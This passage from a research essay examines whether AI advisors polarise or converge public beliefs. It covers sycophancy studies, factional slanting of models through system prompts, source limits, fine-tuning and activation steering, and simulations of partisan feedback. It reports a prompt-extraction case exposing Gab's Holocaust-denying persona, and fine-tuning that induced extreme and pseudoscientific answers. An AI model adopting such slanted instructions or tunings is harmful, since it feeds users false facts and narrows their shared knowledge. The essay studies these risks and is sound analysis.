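Ibrahim and colleagues have come closest to testing what happens over time. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems in 12 sessions. The researchers chose problems in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical approval could do harm.

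Users of the sycophantic chatbot did not become more certain of their views over the three weeks, and their intellectual humility was no different from that of users of the neutral chatbot. They did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot, and by the end were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral chatbot's users (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

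This is some evidence against the idea that small effects add up across conversations. If every conversation raised certainty by the four points that Rathje's team found, and none of the increase faded, 12 conversations would raise it by almost 50 points. There was no increase close to that size. However, participants picked from 16 personal topics, so they had little reason to keep returning to one belief, and that repetition drives the spiral in Chandra's simulation. The researchers also erased the chat history after every session, so the chatbot could not carry an opinion from one conversation into the next.

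No study has yet followed people's political and factual beliefs over months of using an assistant that remembers its users. At MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are running an experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy and whether developers could adjust the level for each user. However, the experiment concerns economic decisions.

A direct test would randomly assign a few thousand people to use an ordinary assistant with memory on, the same assistant with memory off, or no assistant, for at least six months. Before and after, researchers would ask them factual questions that good public records can answer, such as whether crime in their city rose, and how sure they were of their answers. The researchers would also need to record which facts the assistant gave each person, because people follow other news as well. If Democrats and Republicans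 moved apart on these questions in the memory group but not in the other two, that would be strong evidence that an assistant that agrees with users based on what it remembers about them divides their beliefs about facts. If Democrats and Republicans moved closer together in both assistant groups than in the group without one, the moderating effect that Conlon and Schwardmann found in three-minute chats would look more durable than most of the experts they surveyed expected.

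## How open models are tuned to serve one faction

Memory adapts an assistant to one person at a time, but a party, church or media company can give all its supporters an advisor with the same slant. From least to most effort, it can write a system prompt, restrict the sources the assistant may search, fine-tune a model on a small set of examples, or retrain one on a large body of text. System prompts and source restrictions also work on models rented from someone else, and several slanted assistants already available to the public rely on them.

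### System prompts

A paragraph of instructions can change most of a model's stated political opinions. For *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), Bućan, Sočec and colleagues wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words, ranging from moderate to hardline. Some were economically left-wing or right-wing, and others were socially libertarian or authoritarian. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi, had to respond to 70 political statements with one of five labels, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Each model did this ten times under each persona and ten times with no persona, giving 63,700 responses.

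The persona explained about 88% of the variance (the spread) in economic scores and 93% of the variance in scores for progress versus tradition. The choice of model explained less than 3% of either. The persona figures are high partly because the team chose personas that covered the whole political range. The low figure for the models is more informative, since a model that gave similar answers under every persona would have raised it. Under the authoritarian personas, the models also tended to shift on the same questions, so it may not matter much which one a faction uses.

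A prompt can dictate factual claims too. In early 2024, the far-right social network Gab launched almost 100 chatbots, including versions of Adolf Hitler and Donald Trump. Gilbert reported in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that the default assistant, Arya, revealed its instructions when given prompts designed to extract them. The instructions included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated. You are against vaccines."

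Putting a persona in the model's instructions is the cheapest method. At $2.50 per million input tokens, a 250-word persona adds less than a tenth of a cent to each answer. But the Gab case shows that users can sometimes expose the instructions, and it is less clear how well a model keeps to its persona when a user argues with it. Bućan and colleagues asked only for labels, so their result applies to opinions on a questionnaire, not to long conversations about facts.

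### Restricted sources

Trump Media, which owns the social network Truth Social, launched an assistant called Truth Search AI in August 2025, using technology rented from the search company Perplexity. Axios reporters put the same seven questions, including whether Trump lost the 2020 election, to this assistant and to Perplexity's public website (*Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources*, 2025). Most answers were similar, but the two systems had no sources in common. Fox News was the most common or only source for every Truth Social answer, while Perplexity's own site cited Wikipedia, NPR and Politico, among others.

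The assistant's answers contradicted Trump despite its conservative sources. Harwell (2025) reported in *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* that its answers stated that tariffs are a tax on Americans, nobody stole the 2020 election, and violent crime in Washington had fallen. Asked to name the best president, it cited a Fox News article reporting that Barack Obama was the most popular living president. News outlets with opposed editorial lines still report many of the same events, so choosing friendly outlets doesn't by itself produce a separate set of facts.

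It could still leave people with fewer facts in common. If a Truth Social user and a Perplexity user disagree about a crime figure, each will have a source to cite that the other may dismiss.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) combined both methods. They built a left-wing and a right-wing fact-checker from GPT-5.1, limited each to outlets on its own side, and instructed it to convey that side's principles. Both bots also had to cite a fact-checking organization where possible. In two experiments, 705 Americans used them to check political headlines, half of which were false.

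The left-wing bot correctly labeled 88–91% of the true headlines and 90–91% of the false ones. The right-wing bot correctly labeled 80–86% and 85–91%. Even if the bots never mislabeled the same true headline, both correctly labeled at least 68% of the true headlines. The required fact-checking sources probably helped, but a faction building its own advisor could leave them out.

When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in it fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as it rose when the bot correctly called a true headline true. In most cases, it made little difference how far people thought the bot's politics were from their own.

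Web searching costs more than prompting. He and colleagues paid about $0.48 per participant for searches covering eight headlines, or six cents per headline. At that rate, a million supporters who each checked one claim a day would cost a faction about $60,000 daily.

### Light fine-tuning

A faction can change the model itself with little data. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes how researchers tuned two open models, Llama and Mistral. They gave each model a question with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and trained it to favor one over the other. They used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which makes small adjustments instead of reworking the whole network.

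The best-known early example is RightWingGPT, which the researcher David Rozado made in 2023 by fine-tuning a GPT-3 model. He describes it in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) as designed to favor traditional families, Christian morality, low taxes and small government. He reported for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, that the computing cost only $300. Rozado could not afford to host it for the public, and it can no longer run because OpenAI retired its base model in 2024.

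Rozado later built two politically opposed models from GPT-3.5-Turbo for about $2,000, according to *How Chatbots became Political*. RightWingGPT's training material included National Review, and LeftWingGPT's included The New Yorker. Unlike a tuned open-weight model, both depended on OpenAI's servers.

More recent experiments needed far fewer examples. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in dry academic prose. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday tastes, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Putting five of the training examples in the system prompt shifted its opinions the same way, but less. The researchers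 found the same pattern in Google's open model Gemma-3.

The tuning also had side effects that a faction might not want. The economics answers used for tuning contained no slurs or conspiracy theories, and they passed OpenAI's moderation. Yet the right-tuned model gave extreme answers in 28% of samples when researchers asked it open questions, such as its opinion of Black people. The original model gave none. A model tuned on conservative-sounding answers about music gave extreme answers in 51% of samples. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-tuned economics model argued that redistributing power usually takes actual or threatened violence.

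Some of these side effects were factual errors. One right-tuned version attributed most of the IQ gap between Black and white people to genes, a pseudoscientific claim that was absent from its training on economics. Tuning directly on falsehoods did more damage. Training on 100 pseudoscientific answers about food safety lowered the model's score for challenging dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on marketing copy for supplements lowered it to 0.59, even though research supported every claim in the copy.

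Someone who has a model's parameters can also change its outlook without training it. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers shifted models' political answers in several languages by altering the output of attention heads, the components that determine how parts of the text influence one another. This requires more technical skill than writing a prompt, but it leaves no written instruction that a user could extract with a clever question.

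### Heavier retraining

A faction with more money could continue training a model on a large collection of its own books, articles and sermons, or build one from scratch and choose all of its training data. This might change what the model knows as well as how it talks. The Argument suggests that a useful right-wing model would cost a few hundred million dollars. That figure is a guess, but it is about a million times what Rozado spent.

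The American broadcaster Glenn Beck has promoted George AI, which sounds like a model tuned to serve one faction. According to *Glenn Beck Launches George AI to Combat Leftist Historical Narratives* (2025), a sympathetic blog post, it uses only founding-era writings such as the Federalist Papers and sermons of the time. That is very little text for training a modern language model, so the restriction more likely applies to what the assistant can consult than to its training data. If so, it could quote the founders accurately and still give a selective picture of their era.

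### What has reached the public

Researchers have built factional models by tuning the open models Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Among consumer products, however, Truth Search AI and Grok are closed services, and it is unclear which model Gab started from. So open models have made factional tuning easy, but there is little evidence yet that the factional advisors people use are built on them.

The Bulwark, a political news site, tested Truth Search AI again in November 2025. The New Republic reports that the assistant's answers still contradicted Trump on subjects such as who pays for tariffs. *Trump’s Truth Social hits rock bottom as users flee and stock crashes* (Yemi, 2026) cites Similarweb figures showing that Truth Social averaged 260,000 daily users in September 2026, down from 420,000 in June 2025. Even if all of them used the assistant, its audience would be a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's.

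Gab was still promoting Arya in 2025, when its chief executive, Andrew Torba, told users that Arya was the only model to test consistently as right-wing. FCAS, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, warned that Arya was also answering people on X, where many would not know who had made it. The Antisemitism Research Center called Arya a fringe tool. Torba has claimed that its popularity is rising, but there are no reliable public figures on how popular it is.

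A chatbot's claims can also reach people who don't use it. Uncensored AI, a chatbot from Omaha, Nebraska, is marketed as a source of unfiltered information. Thomas and Schumann (*Uncensored AI*, 2026) report that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found the chatbot spreading false claims that Israeli agents killed the activist Charlie Kirk and that Trump staged attempts on his own life. Influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X posted screenshots of such answers as evidence. The number of people who use the chatbot directly is unknown.

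Grok has a far larger potential audience, since X has about 250 million daily users, though that isn't a count of Grok users. In October 2025, Musk's company also launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a rival to Wikipedia. It gives every reader the same article, so it isn't an advisor, but assistants that search the web can draw on it.

Religious groups have their own chatbots. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, Dennis Petri describes one from Gloo, a faith technology company, that fits its spiritual answers to the user's existing beliefs. This is personalization more than factional tuning, because a Baptist and a Catholic could get different answers from the same product. Petri also turned down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot, objecting that a worldview is only "a costume" if anyone can install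 it with a system prompt.

On the left, LeftWingGPT is a research model, not a public service. Progressives may have less reason to build an alternative. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested leading models for The Washington Post and found that ChatGPT's model answered nearly every political question with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini's gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

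Outside the United States, the slant can come from a country's dominant technology company. Thomas and Schumann describe tests of Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, on subjects such as the war in Ukraine. Its answers in Russian mostly matched the Kremlin's position. In Ukrainian, it usually either refused to answer or took the Kremlin's position, and in English it refused to answer. Russian and Ukrainian speakers could therefore get different accounts of the war, or none, without choosing a partisan product.

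### Whether models resist

The Argument maintains that models are hard to shift politically because developers train them on largely liberal English text, whose influence persists through later fine-tuning. A Chinese developer told Collier something similar, describing the Communist Party's influence on Chinese models as a crude layer over the same outlook other models have.

Grok's record partly supports this. xAI had to reverse much of its 2025 attempt to make the chatbot less politically correct, and in the Post's 2026 test even Grok used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. But its conservative answers on abortion in Timoneda's audit suggest that its political slant can be changed on some subjects.

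Rozado's later work casts doubt on the training-data explanation. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*, models looked close to neutral before fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning causes the lean. But the untuned models' answers were often incoherent, and a lean from the training data might show up only once a model can answer coherently. If fine-tuning is responsible, a faction can start with an untuned open model and apply its own fine-tuning instead.

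A model's opinions are easy to shift. Bućan and colleagues did it with a paragraph, and Graham and colleagues did it with 200 examples. It is harder to shift them by a chosen amount, on chosen subjects, without the model also endorsing things that would embarrass its owner. The researchers could accept extreme answers because they weren't selling anything, but xAI has to keep a mass-market product respectable. That may explain its trouble with Grok better than any resistance in the model does.

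Facts seem harder to change consistently, though no study described here compared the two directly. Suppose a campaign wants its advisor to say that a city had 148 murders when the police recorded 212. One line in the system prompt may be enough to produce the false total. But a user who asks for monthly figures could get twelve numbers that add up to 212, and a web search could turn up the police report. The campaign would have to falsify the related facts too. Uncensored AI gave inconsistent answers in tests by Thomas and Schumann. It denied the Holocaust and called the "Great Replacement" a documented policy, but it sometimes gave more careful answers when they repeated questions.

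An operator that doesn't like a fact can more easily stop the assistant from mentioning it. The Trump administration launched a chatbot on America.gov on September 29, 2026. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot said that day that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. Asked the same question the next day, it said it did not analyze past elections. It still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever. It isn't clear whether officials changed its settings, but such a restriction would take one sentence in a system prompt. A refusal also gives the user no claim to check, unlike a false murder count.

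### How good an advisor a faction can build

In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, the breakaway Christian Coalition had to use models years behind the best. That handicap is now much smaller, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by months.

A faction can now download a model that is already good at ordinary tasks and change only its slant. This matters because few people would keep using an advisor that shared their politics but got their tax forms wrong. In experiments by Graham and colleagues, political tuning left accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, within one percentage point of the original model's. But GSM8K is easy for current models, and the food-safety experiment shows that careless tuning can damage a model's judgment.

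Model size creates another difficulty for conservative groups. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found that larger models leaned further toward the libertarian left than smaller ones, so a group that wants the most capable model may have to change its political leaning more. The group would also need to pay for powerful servers. The Argument points out that older models can now run on a single workstation, which a local party branch could afford, but its members would have to prefer that model to the newer ones they can use elsewhere for free.

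## Whether political sorting drives models apart

A local party branch can now afford its own AI advisor, but the advisor will divide public knowledge only if the party's supporters choose it over ChatGPT. Such political sorting could also change the models. If each company retrains its model on feedback from its own users, a model with mostly Republican users could drift to the right and one with mostly Democratic users to the left. Each group would then have more reason to keep using its model.

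### Choosing among four AI systems

The best evidence that politics affects people's choice of AI system comes from an experiment with 1,884 Americans. *Political identity drives choice of large language models*, a 2026 working paper by Michael Heseltine, Christopher Bail and colleagues, describes the experiment, and *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Participants evaluated answers from four systems and later chose one to use when accurate answers would earn them money. The experiment randomly varied whether participants saw brand names or neutral labels, and whether political or general knowledge questions came first.

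Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later one, when participants could earn money for accuracy. The chance to earn money did not eliminate the gap, but it may not be why the gap grew, because the tasks also differed in other ways.

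These gaps are modest. With only two systems and parties of equal size, a gap of 19.9 points would give each system an audience split about 60/40 between the parties, and a gap of 10.3 points would make the split about 55/45.

Participants also tended to stick with a system, with 71% returning to one they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random. The paper's estimates imply repeat rates of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names, so people often returned even when they didn't know whose system it was.

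It is less clear whether Republicans choose Grok for its answers. The essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans who rated the major models of late summer 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing. Yet *@Grok Is This True?* found that Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks on X. Perhaps they liked Musk, or had heard that Grok was conservative. If people choose a chatbot for reasons like these, its answers could change a good deal without affecting who uses it.

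The same essay reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers. Another essay in the same newsletter, *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, cites research in which people preferred personalized chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed. People may prefer neutral answers when asked to judge them and still enjoy talking to a chatbot that agrees with them.

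### Which chatbots each party uses

Surveys of ordinary use show much less sorting than the experiment does. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats, including people who lean toward each party, use chatbots. Bloom and Makridis (2026) report in *The Politics of AI* that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, but the gap disappears after adjusting for education, industry and occupation.

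Republicans and Democrats also seem to use the same chatbots. In EMI Research Solutions' market research survey *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days, and the platforms ranked in the same order in every political group. If the parties were equal in size, about 52% of ChatGPT's partisan users would be Republican. Respondents probably use chatbots more than most people, since Pew found that only 44% of adults use ChatGPT at all.

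Few American adults use Grok or Claude, the brands that divided participants in the experiment. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 8% use Grok and 6% use Claude. Familiarity with them also differs little by party. EMI Research Solutions' *Who Knows Generative AI?* found that 19% of both Republicans and Democrats were familiar with Claude, as were 18% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats with Grok.

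This could change, because attitudes toward the industry have begun to divide by party. In 2024, Pew found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to trust companies to develop AI responsibly. By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in them.

### Training two copies of a model on partisan feedback

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether a partisan audience can change a model. They used OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions with Democrats' and Republicans' answers, and picked the 500 training questions on which the parties differed most. For each question, a model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the survey's options.

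The researchers then simulated 50 users per question. Each simulated Democrat or Republican preferred the answer most popular among real members of their party and rejected the least popular one. The researchers trained two identical copies of the model, one on feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on feedback from a 90% Republican audience. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to make preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so.

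Finally, both copies answered 160 new questions on which the parties differed widely. The team repeated the whole procedure five times with each of three open models. On average, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B.

Two copies can also differ by chance, so the researchers checked the direction of the differences. They scored each answer by subtracting its support among Republicans from its support among Democrats. In all five runs of every model, the copy with the Democratic audience had the higher average score. If the direction were random, the chance of this happening in all five runs of any one model would be 1 in 32.

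The effect was much smaller when the training was weaker. With a third of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%.

The changes sometimes spread to subjects that the feedback had not covered. The researchers trained the copies on three of four subjects and tested them on the fourth, such as economic policy. Qwen's copies still chose different answers 33.7–39.8% of the time, depending on the wording of the instructions, and kept at least about two-thirds of their original partisan gap. Mistral's copies differed along party lines mainly on economics and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies differed too, but not consistently in the expected direction. Some of these tests were very small. The one on foreign policy had only eight questions.

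More feedback of the same kind also pushed models further apart. In a single run with a smaller Qwen model, raising the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 increased the share of different answers from 20.6% to 32.9%. The model received the same partisan preferences more often, but the users' opinions were no more extreme.

### How choice and training could reinforce each other

Törnberg and colleagues simulated 100 rounds in which 5,000 users choose among four models and the models learn from them. Every user has a fixed political position x between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and every model has a position z on the same scale. Users form two equal groups centered at −0.4 and 0.4, and the models start close to 0.

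A model's appeal to a user is

U = −α|x − z| + ρs

Here |x − z| is the political distance between the user and the model, and α is how much users care about that distance. The value of s is 1 if the user chose the same model in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the extra appeal of returning to it. The probability that a user chooses a model is its e^U divided by the sum of e^U for all models.

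Suppose a user at 0.4 chooses between models at −0.1 and 0.1, and ρ is 0. She picks the closer model 69% of the time if α = 4 and 55% of the time if α = 1.

After users choose, each model updates by the rule

z(t+1) = z(t) + η(f − z(t)) − λz(t)

Here z(t) is the model's position after t rounds, and f is the average political position expressed in its users' feedback. In each round, the model moves a fraction η of the distance to f, and regularization of strength λ pulls it back toward a neutral position at 0.

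A fixed audience that is 90% right-leaning and 10% left-leaning gives f = 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.016 after one round. It settles where the two pulls balance, at z = ηf/(η + λ), or about 0.27. Raising λ to 0.05 lowers that position to 0.16. A 60/40 audience is closer to the sorting in the choice experiment. With the original λ, it gives f = 0.08, and the model settles near 0.07.

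In the full simulation, each model's audience can change. A model that starts slightly to the right attracts slightly more right-leaning users, learns from them, moves further right and attracts more of them. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral". It can happen without any company intending it. The models mostly keep their initial order from left to right. When the researchers let users choose as usual but shuffled their feedback among the models, the divergence largely disappeared.

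### When the differences grow

The spiral starts only if users care enough about political fit and models respond strongly enough to feedback relative to regularization. For models near the center and with ρ = 0, the two rules imply an approximate condition:

αa > 1 + λ/η

where a is the average user's distance from the center, about 0.41 in this simulation. If one model is slightly to the right of another, the average positions of their audiences differ by about αa times as much. The audiences have to be further apart than the models for feedback to separate the models, and the λ/η term is the additional distance needed to overcome regularization.

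With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, α has to exceed about 2.9. The choice experiment can't show whether it does, because the same party gap could come from people who care a lot about small differences or a little about large ones. Törnberg and colleagues therefore calculated α under two assumptions about how far apart participants thought the systems were. The 10.3-point gap gives 1.03 or 2.07, and the 19.9-point gap gives 2.02 or 4.03. Only the highest of these exceeds 2.9, and the main simulation uses α = 4.

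Weaker training raises the threshold for divergence. The researchers estimated η at 0.017–0.019 for their weaker training method, which puts the threshold at about 3.8. But users' tendency to return to the same model makes divergence more likely, so models could still diverge in a market just below the threshold. The researchers found plausible cases on both sides of the threshold, and they don't predict that models will diverge.

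They also emphasize that the 90/10 audiences were a stress test, not an estimate of current sorting. Simulated feedback on multiple-choice questions is much simpler than the feedback companies collect, and commercial training differs from the method they used. They did not test whether people would notice the differences that partisan feedback creates and choose accordingly, but they propose a blinded experiment in which people choose between the two trained copies.

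Another difference is that probably only a small part of the feedback companies receive is about politics. Van Green found that few Americans used chatbots for election information, even shortly before the midterms. Training a model on a thumbs-up for a working spreadsheet formula should not shift its politics left or right.

### Pooling feedback

If training on feedback from separate audiences makes models diverge, developers could instead train them on feedback from everyone. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on the smaller Qwen model by replacing part of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The middle column below shows the approximate party mix, assuming that population is evenly split.

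| Share of feedback pooled | Approximate party mix | Questions answered differently |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 90/10 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80/20 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70/30 | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60/40 | 10.0% |
| 100% | 50/50 | 3.8% |

The copies still differed on 3.8% of questions under full pooling because each received feedback from a different random sample of users. The larger party gap in the choice experiment would produce roughly a 60/40 mix, and at that mix the copies differed on one question in ten. This is a rough guide at best, since each figure comes from a single run of a very small model, but it suggests that present levels of sorting would make models differ on far fewer questions than the headline figure of 41%.

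ChatGPT's feedback is already pooled in this sense if its audience is as evenly divided as the market research suggests. Pooling matters more for a product with a one-sided audience, but its developer would need feedback from people who don't use it. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards and independent audits. They expect companies to be reluctant because they want to protect their data and please their existing customers. A company that wanted a conservative or progressive model would have even less reason to cooperate.

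Pooling also requires someone to decide whose preferences count. Feedback from the whole population would favor majority opinions, and a religious minority might find that every assistant had moved away from its views. The researchers want the public to have a say in this decision, rather than leaving it to market share or to whichever users give the most feedback.

### One model that adapts to both parties

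A company could keep users from both parties by building one model that answers each party differently. Törnberg and colleagues explored this by training models on equal amounts of feedback from Democrats and Republicans, labeling each example with the user's party. Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19–24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on 3–4%. By contrast, when the main experiment trained each copy of a model on one party's feedback, Qwen's copies moved furthest apart and Mistral's moved the least.

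This is weak evidence that personalization within one model could replace some of the splitting between models. Each model was trained only once, and the researchers describe the finding as exploratory. Both could also happen, with people choosing a congenial model and then receiving congenial answers from it.

Commercial models already adapt in this way to some extent. Törnberg and Schimmel found large shifts when users stated their party. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, Princeton's pre-election study of ChatGPT users, found a much smaller effect in ordinary accounts. Two AI judges rated the answers for partisan slant without being told whether memory was on. In the preliminary results, turning memory on moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The difference seemed to come from emphasis, because the researchers found no substantial change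 in sources or tone.

This kind of tailoring is harder to audit than a split between a left-wing and a right-wing product, because anyone could compare those two products by asking both the same question.

### Whether models on the market are diverging

Current models differ politically, but there is little sign that their audiences caused the differences. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots, two of them openly political. Only Grok had changed much in response to politics in Washington, and Musk's efforts to make it less "woke" are enough to explain that change without user feedback.

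*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports that liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model tested except Grok, whose answers leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. Models that lean the same way can still differ in how strongly they lean. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%. If audiences determined these leans, Claude should lean further left than GPT-5.5, since Democrats favored Claude in the choice experiment and both parties use ChatGPT.

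Models differ much more when researchers force them to choose. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports a test by the research group Convovo. The group asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American elections, three times each, and told them not to evade the question. Among the answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time.

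Convovo used the developer interfaces with web search. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and even through the developer interfaces, GPT refused 313 times out of 1,437 and Grok 375 times. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections. The models can evidently express opposite partisan preferences, but app users may never see them. Voting recommendations also aren't factual claims, so these results are weak evidence about whether the models would give the two parties different facts.

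### Choosing a partisan fact-checker

The left-wing and right-wing fact-checking bots built by He and colleagues provide a more direct test of what happens when people sort themselves. In the first of two experiments, 412 people used both bots in random order. In the second, 293 people chose one after seeing examples of the news outlets each relied on, including The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left-wing bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-wing bot.

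Among participants who could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-wing bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-wing one. About a quarter of moderates also picked the right-wing bot. Sorting was much stronger than in the experiment with four commercial systems, probably because the lists of outlets made the bots' politics obvious. Even so, if liberals had been paired with conservatives at random, both people would have used the same bot in about 39% of pairs.

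Feedback from either bot helped people judge headlines more accurately. Trust in true headlines rose by about a point on the five-point scale when a bot confirmed them, and trust in false headlines fell by an average of 0.78–0.85 points when a bot correctly called them false. The main exception was in the first experiment, where people's trust in true headlines that favored the other party rose less if they thought the bot's politics were far from their own.

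The bots' wrong answers also affected trust in headlines. Wrongly rejecting a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as confirming it raised trust. Trust in a false headline rose by 0.27–0.45 points when a bot called it true. University of Washington researchers found that people were similarly open to influence when they made political decisions with help from ChatGPT. Both Democrats and Republicans leaned toward the bias of the version they used, even if it was the other party's.

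These results weaken the case that sorting leads to fragmentation. People can choose advisors along party lines and still hear mostly the same facts, as they did here because both bots were usually right. The left-wing bot correctly labeled about 90% of the true headlines and the right-wing bot about 83%. If every liberal had used the first and every conservative the second, only one side would have received the correct label for between 7% and 27% of the true headlines, depending on how much the bots' errors overlapped.

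Sorting may also moderate opinions while keeping people in separate camps. A Financial Times analysis quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* found that Grok nudged people toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the center-left. On average, all of them moved hardliners away from extreme positions, even after accounting for partisan differences in platform use. The feedback simulation is compatible with this result because regularization keeps each model closer to the center than its average user. A user at 0.6 who consults a model at 0.27 will hear a more moderate view, but a user at 0.1 could be drawn further from the center. The simulation can't show the overall effect because its users' opinions are fixed.

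Some risk remains even when both advisors are usually right. Before the second fact-checking experiment, liberals and conservatives trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. After people used the bots they had chosen, conservatives trusted these headlines slightly less than liberals did, even though the bots had correctly called them true. The gap didn't appear in the first experiment, where everyone used both bots. He and colleagues suspect that conservatives distrusted the fact-checking sites the bots cited, but that doesn't explain why the gap appeared only when people chose their own bots.

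## How private advice adds up to better or worse collective judgment

Conservatives and liberals who chose their own fact-checking bots ended up trusting accurate wire-service headlines to slightly different degrees. Whether small gaps like this harm public decisions depends on how people's judgments combine when they vote, argue and add to shared knowledge. Nobody has measured this directly for AI advisors, so most of what we know comes from arithmetic and simulation.

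### A vote among 101 people

Suppose 101 residents vote on whether a new policing policy reduced crime. Each has a 60% chance of finding the right answer, and their errors are independent. On average about 61 will be right, and the chance that a majority is right is about 98%. The French mathematician Condorcet published this reasoning, now called his jury theorem, in 1785. The group does far better than its members because mistakes made for unrelated reasons mostly cancel out.

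If all 101 residents vote as one AI advisor recommends, and that advisor is also right 60% of the time, their unanimous vote will be right only 60% of the time. Giving each faction its own advisor doesn't help if one faction has 51 members and the other has 50, because the larger faction always wins and is right only when its advisor is.

An advisor that agrees with each voter changes no votes, so the majority is still right 98% of the time. The table adds intermediate cases. It assumes that separate advisors make independent errors and that every advisor people follow is right 60% of the time, except in the last row.

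| How the 101 residents decide | Majority is right | Each resident is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone judges independently | 98% | 60% |
| Advisors echo each resident's own view | 98% | 60% |
| 20 follow one advisor, 81 judge independently | 73% | 60% |
| 40 follow one advisor, 40 follow another, 21 judge independently | 76% | 60% |
| 51 follow one advisor, 50 follow another | 60% | 60% |
| All follow one advisor | 60% | 60% |
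| All follow one advisor that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |

A shared advisor can make the majority less accurate even if most people ignore it. Twenty followers are enough to lower the majority's accuracy from 98% to 73%, because they all vote the same way. Two rival advisors can also be better than one. When 80 people divide equally between two advisors, the remaining 21 decide the vote whenever the advisors disagree, and the majority is right 76% of the time. If all 80 followed the same advisor, the majority would be right only 60% of the time.

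The last row supports the hope for convergence. With a common advisor that is right 90% of the time, the vote is slightly worse than with independent residents, but each resident is right far more often. Individual accuracy matters more for decisions people make alone, such as whether to vaccinate a child. The common advisor would improve the vote only if it were right more than 98% of the time. ChatGPT may well meet that standard on whether vaccines do more harm than good, but neither Grok nor Perplexity comes close on disputed posts.

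An assistant that slants its answers according to each user's party also creates two voting blocs, even though everyone uses the same product.

### Where the jury calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the question has a right answer, that voters are right more often than not, that they vote for what they believe, and that their errors are independent. It does not apply to questions such as whether abortion should be legal. If a campaign misled voters so badly that each had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

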